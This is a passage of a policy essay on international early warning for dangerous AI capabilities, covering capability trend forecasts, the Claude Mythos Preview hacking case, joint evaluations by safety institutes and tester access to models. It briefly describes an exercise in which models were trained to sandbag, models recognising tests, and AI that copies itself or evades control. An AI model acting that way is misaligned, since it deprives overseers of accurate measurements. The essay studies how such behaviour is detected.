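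This method is hard to apply to the newest models. In January METR had few tasks left that those models couldn't do, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the dangerous length were 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the faster rate would put the warning line at 44 hours, far beyond what METR could reliably measure at the time. Its November update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

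Some critics think the trends exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If dangerous work is as messy as a company's research, a threshold based on benchmarks will trigger a warning much too early. This objection is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because hacking attempts, like benchmark tasks, can be checked immediately for success.

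The rate of progress can also change. Before reasoning models, Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year. An institute that used this rate in September 2024 would have allowed 4 points for eight months of progress, but models would have gained those points in about three and a half months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the turning point is uncertain even in hindsight.

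The slope may have changed again. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. If Epoch's trend sped up by the same factor, the warning line in the worked example would have to move from 12 points below the threshold to about 21 points below it.

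### A test case: Claude Mythos Preview

Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest changes to predict from a trend, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one. It shows what a warning threshold for hacking might have achieved in spring 2026.

There had been signs of faster progress, but they didn't show when the next jump would come. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that models were already capable hackers throughout 2025 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. That same month, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks.

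Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could first find and fix flaws in their own software.

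For the next two months, outsiders disagreed about whether the alarm was justified. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests without causing a catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put the odds that people had overstated Mythos' abilities at 50/50. He hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had published an alarmed explainer within days of the announcement.

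Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, cleared up much of the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of the model, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had a much stronger one. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show the difference. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. The stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

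This finding applies mainly to exploiting flaws, meaning building a working attack on a known weakness. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An alert in April that read only "much better at hacking" would have combined a well-supported claim about exploiting flaws with a doubtful one about finding them.

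Suppose governments had set a hacking threshold at about the level of Mythos Preview, with a warning line as many months below it as in the worked example. If progress had followed the trend, the line would have given ten and a half months' warning. A seven-month jump would have cut that to three and a half months, less than the five set aside for deciding and responding. If the jump was really three months, the line would have given enough warning, provided testers noticed promptly. If it was 13, the model would have passed the line and the threshold together, giving no warning.

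Even this is generous, because the index that revealed the jump did not exist in April. METR added a time horizon for the early version on 8 May, a month after the announcement, with a notice that the longest measurements were unreliable. Glasswing's members had been using the model for about eleven weeks when the Five Eyes agencies declared in June that the timeline was "not years, it is months" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*).

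The jump may have been more predictable from inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the existing trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. In his view, the change was that developers could make models bigger again. If he is right, a forecast based on the size of the next model would have been more accurate than one based on elapsed time, but only the developer knows that size in advance.

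Anthropic's decision to hold the model back gave other people time to prepare. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model from the same family, to the public with safeguards. It has kept separate public and restricted versions since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but the public version has strong safeguards and only vetted users can access the other.

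Openly downloadable models took longer to catch up. In November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that one of them, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders had about seven months between the announcement and that demonstration because one company showed restraint and its competitors were behind. A shared system could not rely on either.

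### A jump in biology would be harder to see

Hacking tests produce clear successes, but tests of scientific work can be harder to interpret. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on two difficult scientific scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

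Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but objected that nobody had said what score would have changed the answer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such decisions as coming down to "vibes": the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers rise a little, and then it decides. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the failings that hold these models back, and he is not convinced that this method would catch the change in advance.

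His doubt seems justified. The time saved nearly doubled between two models while feasibility stayed low, and without a threshold set beforehand, evaluators could base their conclusion on either number. Setting one would help with gradual progress, because evaluators could no longer explain away each small rise, but it would not help much if a single new technique suddenly made the model's plans feasible. Testers would have to look for such techniques themselves, both before and after release.

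An article on gentic.news adds that placing a threshold at the final danger biases decisions towards "not crossed", because uncertain evidence never quite proves that the threshold has been crossed. Intermediate warning levels would reverse this, since a developer would have to show that a model was still below them. Anthropic's behaviour partly supports this, as it applied the protections for novel weapons to Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold for them.

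### Weighing false alarms against missed crossings

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what the two mistakes would cost. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the harm that the response would prevent if the alarm were real. If the probability of a crossing is p, responding for nothing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and failing to respond has an expected cost of p × L. Responding is the better choice when:

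p > C ÷ (C + L)

For example, if failing to respond to a real danger would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, a government should act when the probability of danger is above 10%. If the two harms are equal, it should act only above 50%. A confidential message to another government does little harm if the concern proves wrong, so weak evidence can justify it. Delaying a product that millions of people want requires much stronger evidence. This is a reason to have several responses, each with its own standard of evidence, instead of a single alarm.

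False alarms also make later warnings less effective. In the same illustration, if past mistakes led half of the recipients to ignore alerts, the benefit would halve, and the probability needed to justify a warning would rise from 10% to 18%. Governments can limit the damage by choosing responses that are useful even if the warning is wrong. The organisations in Project Glasswing fixed real flaws, which would have been useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

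It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. In October, Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that data showed cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release in June. That could mean the model was less dangerous than people feared, that its safeguards and the security fixes worked, or that attackers were slow to adopt such tools. Governments should judge a capability warning by whether the model had the capability described, which testers can check, rather than by whether a disaster followed.

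If governments fail to notice that an AI model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, they may be unable to reverse the consequences. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may be unable to recognise a point of no return in AI development and should therefore err on the side of caution. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary laptop drive, so a government would struggle to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

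Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this argument to support preparing for limits on training. He leaves open whether governments will want such limits, and imposing them on a false alarm could delay useful medicine and science for years. His point about irreversibility is more persuasive for a smaller step, such as delaying the publication of a model's weights by a month. The developer would lose a month, but publishing the weights by mistake can't be undone. A moderate chance that the model has crossed a threshold should be enough to justify the delay.

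### Who should set the balance

Developers are badly placed to choose the level of proof on their own, because they lose sales from false alarms while other people suffer most of the harm from missed crossings. In the illustration where society should act at a 10% probability of a crossing, a developer that bore the whole cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing would wait until the probability passed 53%.

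Companies have sometimes been more cautious than this predicts. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI tightened its security before confirming that Astra was at the Critical level. Reputation, fear of regulation and real concern may all play a part, and an alarming announcement also advertises a model's abilities. But a company that is cautious about one danger can still make a contested decision about another. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared its threshold for automated AI research crossed, given METR's estimate that AI research at the company had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

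Foreign governments have the opposite bias. A false alarm about an American model does the Kenyan government little harm, so it would prefer to hear about every doubtful case. National institutes fall somewhere in between, but their expertise is in estimating the probability that a model is dangerous, and they have no mandate to decide how many needless delays are acceptable to prevent one attack.

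Institutes should estimate the probability that a model has a dangerous capability and publish how often their past estimates were right, while governments should agree in advance what probability justifies each response. Once a particular model is under discussion, everyone knows whose product would suffer, which makes agreement harder to reach impartially. The alert should give the probability as well as the verdict, so that a country whose hospitals run on old, unpatched software could act on a 20% chance while one with better defences waited for further tests.

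## Getting the same result in different countries

A government that receives a warning from abroad will want its own institute to check it. If that institute gets a different score, officials have to work out whether the difference comes from the model, the test or the testers. Competent institutes can disagree even on a simple test, as three of them found in November 2024.

### One model, three scores

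The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise shortly before the Network's first meeting. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that each institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps. Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The model's error rate was nearly three times as high in Singapore's test as in the American one.

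The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If the warning line had been 93%, the institutes would have disagreed about raising an alarm before the change and agreed after it, even though the model was the same.

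The three countries' results also differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, though this time nobody had made a mistake. On a measure that combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains, Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The American team had asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, written detailed instructions and spent longer improving them. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, but a warning system needs to measure the model's full ability, and the American score is closer to that.

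Institutes can also differ in the number of attempts they allow or the version of the model they receive. The same version may perform differently at two hosting companies if one runs a compressed copy to save money.

### The Network's three exercises

The Network has published two larger exercises since the pilot.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (safeguards); United Kingdom (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); United Kingdom (hacking) |
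| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (safeguards); Mistral Large (hacking) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Prompts on five kinds of harm; two hacking benchmarks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test | 10, in the safeguards strand | 9, in the fraud and data-leak strand |
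| Graders | Software | An AI judge and people, for safeguards | Two AI judges and people, for fraud and data leaks |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Not measured | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

The February exercise mainly tested safeguards. Singapore gave the two models prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with attempts to trick them into ignoring their instructions. An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people fluent in each language then did the same. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement,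 the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge marked the answer as acceptable.

The human marks were not a perfect standard either. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" had expired. A prompt meant to test for copyright abuse was therefore a legal request. For more serious tests, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also notes that the same output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

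Britain's hacking strand went more smoothly because members had learned from the pilot. They agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same testing software, Inspect. The British team ran Cybench's 40 puzzles ten times each in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. According to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the common format saved time members might otherwise have spent reconciling results.

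### Testing agents together

Grading became harder in July 2025, when the Network tested agents, because graders had to judge a whole series of actions as well as the final answer. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with people of about 23% for one AI judge and 28% for the other. When one task asked an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

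The pass rates also mixed safety with competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task just by using a tool incorrectly. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. In English, incorrect tool use caused failures in about 30% of the harmless tasks.

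The hacking tests came closest to what a warning system would do. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, known as E and F, on puzzles from Cybench and Intercode. Each model got ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the score.

Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's Intercode score by about 39% but affected Model F much less.

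These results are only partly reassuring, because both models were weak by 2026 standards. A stronger model may benefit more from a larger token budget, as AISI found in its comparison of simulated network attacks. Two institutes with different budgets could therefore disagree about a new model even if they agreed about an old one.

The test itself also had faults that made the models look less capable than they are. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed internet connections, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone ruined four of ten attempts.

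Reports can also introduce errors. AISI's short summary says that Model F got worse at higher temperatures, but the full report and its data show that it was Model E. An institute that relied on the summary would adjust its test for the wrong model.

Taking part in an exercise doesn't necessarily equip an institute to check an alarm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and marked the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money may not be the only reason. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

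Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by the Network, but smaller groups of members have continued to test together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up to the third exercise, in which the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested agents on 12 routine office and web tasks. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July was closer to a shared early warning because it measured a new model's hacking ability.

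### What the July 2026 guidance requires

The Network's members turned much of this experience into written advice for outside evaluators. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* follows the order of an evaluator's work.

Evaluators first state why they are running a test and exactly what ability it should measure. They then choose an existing benchmark of suitable difficulty, read some of its questions, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. Next they write a protocol covering the prompts, settings and scoring. Everyone should score answers the same way, but evaluators seeking a model's best performance may prompt each model differently.

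Evaluators should improve their prompts on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another, so that the score doesn't reflect prompts tailored to particular questions. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful of others for early experiments. This split doesn't suit small tests. On Cybench, which has 40 puzzles, only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score, and each would be worth 8 to 12 percentage points.

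Evaluators should record the settings, the hosting company and whether the safeguards were on. They should run each question several times and check any AI judge against human marks on a sample. They should number each version of the code and log both the model's answers and the judge's reasoning. Before the full test, they should do small trial runs. Afterwards, they should report the uncertainty and look through the transcripts for cheating, technical faults and signs that the model recognised the test. They should also investigate large differences from the developer's published scores, which may mean their copy of the model is faulty.

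These steps would probably have caught the faults in the joint exercises. However, the guidance covers only the cheapest kind of dangerous-capability testing, which is automatically graded tests that already exist, mostly sets of questions. It excludes tests of agents, red-teaming, assessments that need specialist knowledge, trials of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It therefore does not cover the cyber ranges and expert testing behind the warnings of 2026, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

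It also doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. Two institutes could follow every instruction, get the same score and still disagree about whether it justified an alert. After their Seoul meeting in July, members planned to work on agents next, according to AISI.

### Lessons from measurement science

Laboratories that measure physical quantities have long checked their results against one another. An organiser sends the same sample to all of them, often without revealing the accepted value, and compares their answers. This separates the variation when one laboratory repeats a measurement from the variation between laboratories.

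total variance = variance within a laboratory + variance between laboratories

The pilot shows why AI institutes need both. On SQuAD, the British and American teams reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the standard deviation of the three institutes' scores was 4.7 points. On GSM8K, fixing the code reduced the standard deviation between institutes from 3.4 points to 0.9. Three institutes are too few for precise estimates, but the gap on SQuAD is large enough to leave little doubt that the margins did not indicate what another institute would find.

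Laboratories often test whether two results agree with a ratio:

E = difference between the results ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the two laboratories' margins of error at 95% confidence. If E is above 1, these margins don't explain the difference. For the British and American SQuAD scores, E is about 19 if the reported margins are at 95% confidence, and more than 9 if they are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% margins. On GSM8K, E is still between 1 and 2.1 after the fix. A published alert should therefore include the variation between institutes in its margin of error.

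Institutes could use an open model as their reference sample. Each would keep an identical copy and test it alongside every new model. If an institute's score for the reference model changed, its own set-up would be responsible. If two institutes' scores for the reference model differed by ten points, they would know not to attribute a ten-point difference in their scores for a new model to the model itself.

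The July 2025 results suggest that one reference model wouldn't be enough. Higher temperature hurt Model E's performance much more than Model F's. On Cybench, Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures, compared with 19% for Model F. A correction based on one model could therefore be wrong for another. Institutes would need several reference models and would have to add stronger ones over time. If an old model fails every task on a hard test, they can't use it to detect a difference between two set-ups.

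Blind repeats would stop testers from steering towards the result they expect. A coordinator could send institutes the same model twice under different code names, though experienced testers might recognise it by its style. Blind marking is easier. After feedback on the February exercise, the organisers of the third exercise kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human markers. The February figures may therefore overstate how closely the AI judge and the human markers agreed.

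Each institute would do well to publish two scores for a new model. One would come from fixed settings that every institute uses, to show whether their methods agree. The other would come from the institute's best effort to bring out the ability being tested. If one team gets a model to take over a network and another can't, averaging their results would hide the danger.

### Sharing tests without spoiling them

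Institutes can check each other most thoroughly when they use the same tasks, but each institute that holds a secret task is another place it could leak from. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of leaking the tasks in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A model trained on the leaked answers would get the same inflated score everywhere, and the institutes' agreement would look like strong evidence that the score was accurate.

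Some material is also dangerous in itself. A realistic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons has to describe parts of the work, and a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to a tester. In February 2026 the Network's members still listed what to share as an open question.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by researchers from several countries, argues that rivals can cooperate on risk evaluations, ways of verifying claims and standards for managing risk because these give little competitive advantage. Competing aircraft makers can share safety information for the same reason. This is a good reason for rival countries to exchange methods, but it doesn't remove the danger of leaks.

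More specific proposals divide the material by how sensitive it is. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose, methods, settings and uncertainty, but withholding sensitive weapons and hacking data and details of how to defeat safeguards. For biology, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes between information for the public, information for trusted experts and information that stays inside the organisation. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

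Secrecy makes errors harder to find, and these schemes don't solve that problem. Singapore's scoring fault was found because three teams could read each other's code and transcripts. If only the owner of a test can read it, nobody else can notice a wrong filename. A shared system could give a few cleared staff in each institute full access, use some common tasks alongside each country's private ones, and publish old tasks after replacing them.

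Secure computing may also help keep tests secret from developers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that used it to prevent test questions from leaking. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's institute used its own unreleased prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. A similar arrangement could let several institutes use one secret question set without giving it to the developer. However, a cyber range would be harder to protect than the pilot's prompts because an agent has to work inside it for hours.

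### Why the Network changed its name

The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. The UK became the Network's coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* said the Network's mandate had changed as well as its name.

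Members may have narrowed the Network's purpose from preventing harm to measuring AI well, although its work had been narrow from the start. The July guidance supports the idea of a change, since it helps outside evaluators run sound tests and leaves the interpretation of results to others. But the report on the February 2025 exercise had already warned readers not to take its results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

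The other reading is that a technical purpose makes cooperation easier to sustain, because governments with different aims can still agree on how to run and report a test. The American government had removed "safety" from its institute's name earlier in 2025, and the institute did not take part in that summer's exercise. It then hosted the December meeting at which members confirmed the Network's new name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the standards agency that houses CAISI, says American participation should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Britain presents the same work as a way to build trust.

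The timing fits this second reading but doesn't prove that the name kept the United States involved. The Network has survived and produced its first common guidance, but it has published no joint exercise since the change. Members would probably agree more easily on reference models and blind marking, which are technical matters, than on a common warning line, which would commit them to a view about when a model is dangerous.

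## What laboratories would have to provide

A shared warning system needs laboratories to provide access to their models and reports of new abilities. Institutes cannot run even an agreed test without the model, and a developer usually sees a new ability well before any outsider can. As of December 2026, laboratories mostly grant access voluntarily. The law requires some reports, but mainly about harm that has already happened.

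### What testers can learn at each level of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model's weights.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What a customer, or an attacker posing as one, can get the model to do | Abilities hidden behind refusals and filters |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model itself can do, which is close to what a thief would get | Abilities that the model withholds or that need further training |
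| Permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further | Abilities that a little training brings out, and whether safeguards survive it | Abilities for which nobody has good training examples |
| The model's internals: its weights and its numerical activity as it works | Signs that the model recognises a test or is holding back | Anything researchers can't yet interpret |
| Models used only inside the company | Dangerous abilities before release, and the risks if staff misuse the model or someone steals it | Depends on which of the other kinds of access comes with it |

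For warnings about dangerous capabilities, it matters most that testers can use a model without its safeguards. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, a tester with only the public version would have recorded repeated refusals to questions about evading biological screening and learned little about what the model knew. Testing the public version is still useful for checking whether the safeguards work. AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which lets testers look for weak points without having to guess where they are.

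Testers most need to be able to fine-tune a model when its developer plans to publish the weights. In October 2026 AISI studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. Testers who could only query such a model might have judged it safe.

Training can also reveal that a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In an AISI exercise from December 2025, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried ten ways of detecting them. Training the suspect models on a single correct answer reliably restored the hidden ability. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

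Laboratories are least willing to share their models' internals, because the weights are their most valuable property. A laboratory's own staff could analyze the internals at a tester's request, but the tester would then depend on the laboratory again.

Testers would need access to internal models because a laboratory may use a model for months before releasing it, and testing that begins shortly before launch misses that period. As a reasonable minimum, laboratories would give testers at least a few weeks of access to a version without safeguards of every frontier model, including internal ones, running on the laboratory's own servers. Testers would also need to be able to fine-tune any model whose weights the laboratory plans to publish.

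### What laboratories have agreed to so far

In August 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Late that year it and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across the American government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its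 earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan.

AISI has a similar set of partnerships. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company will develop methods with CAISI for probing unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, and will study high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations with AISI. This is mostly joint research. The announcement sets no deadline for handing over a model and doesn't require Microsoft to report worrying results from its own tests.

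After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the American government considered mandatory reviews of all new models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It chose a voluntary scheme instead. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for testing models' hacking ability, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished the framework and was discussing next steps. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise explains that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers, although the practices it recommends could later become formal standards.

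The European Union is in a stronger position because its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, through the developer's interface or by other technical means. The office can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. This power took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, but the office still needs people who can test the models well.

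Voluntary access can fail without warning. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released the model in September without first giving it to AISI, which had never happened before. Only American organisations received it, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Over the summer, Washington had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation because the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the safeguards. A laboratory that is willing to let a foreign institute test its model may therefore still need its own government's permission.

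Jones does not establish why Anthropic left AISI out. One of Anthropic's models had caused a serious incident in an AISI test about five weeks earlier, which may be part of the reason. But OpenAI, which had a smaller part in the same incident, still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

These agreements also specify little about who else may see the results. A partnership that AISI and its American counterpart signed in April 2024 covers joint tests and shared access to models, so the two institutes can share findings. In its announcement, NIST mentions sharing information but names no foreign recipient. An institute that learns something alarming about an American model may have to ask the developer, and possibly the US government, before telling Kenya or Japan. Settling this beforehand would be quicker, with a standard clause listing which findings an institute may share, with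 whom, and how soon.

### A clearing house for capability reports

Outside testing covers only the models testers receive and the abilities they think to look for. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), an IAPS report that draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a way to disclose the capabilities that such testing misses. Dual-use capabilities are those that people can use for harm or for good, such as finding flaws in software.

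The proposal follows a practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Capabilities are harder to handle this way because a developer can rarely remove one from a model as it would patch a bug. The fix has to happen elsewhere, such as in hospitals' software or in the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want people who can build defences to learn of a capability before anyone who might exploit it. This gives defenders extra time only while outsiders do not know that the capability exists or do not have a model with it.

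The proposal gives each participant one of three roles. "Finders", who discover a capability, can be the developer's staff, evaluators under contract, government testers or independent researchers. They use a standard online form to report to a "coordinator", which would ideally be a government office. The coordinator asks only for the information it needs to identify the kind of danger and send the report to the group of "defenders" that can act on it.

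Each group would cover one danger, and a government agency with relevant expertise would lead it. A report about attacks on power stations would go to the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and one about nuclear weapons to the Department of Energy. The group would check the finding and plan a response with companies and other agencies. If the danger could kill hundreds or thousands of people, it would go to the president and the National Security Council. For some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself or evade control, no agency is obviously responsible, and the coordinator would handle those until it found an agency to take them over.

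O'Brien and colleagues suggest four possible homes for the coordinator, all in existing American departments. They estimate that it would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That comes to $8,000 to $80,000 per report, and 7 to 67 reports per employee. The annual budget is a small price if even one report a year is important. The estimate assumes that most reports come from five to ten leading developers testing roughly every quarter. A public reporting line could attract many more reports of lower quality, so the coordinator would give priority to finders it already trusts.

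Many of the experts thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Under vague definitions, companies that fear being punished for not reporting would report everything and overwhelm the office, while others would stay silent because they couldn't tell whether the law protected them. Several experts also warned against waiting for sudden jumps in capability, because small improvements add up and a system that reacts only to emergencies could miss a danger that develops gradually.

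One of the proposal's worked examples closely resembles the case of Claude Mythos Preview two years later. In the example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A rival country builds a similar model a year later and achieves little with it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic organised the repairs itself through Project Glasswing, and defenders had about seven months instead of a year.

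The United States now has parts of this system. CAISI is the government's main point of contact for AI companies on testing, and its taskforce of experts from several agencies looks like an early form of the defenders' groups. But the executive order that required developers to report their test results to the Commerce Department is no longer in force, and even when it was, in 2024, O'Brien and colleagues doubted that its legal basis could support a permanent system. They wanted Congress to create a new reporting duty with deadlines. They cited American rules that require federal agencies to report computer incidents within an hour and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within 72 hours.

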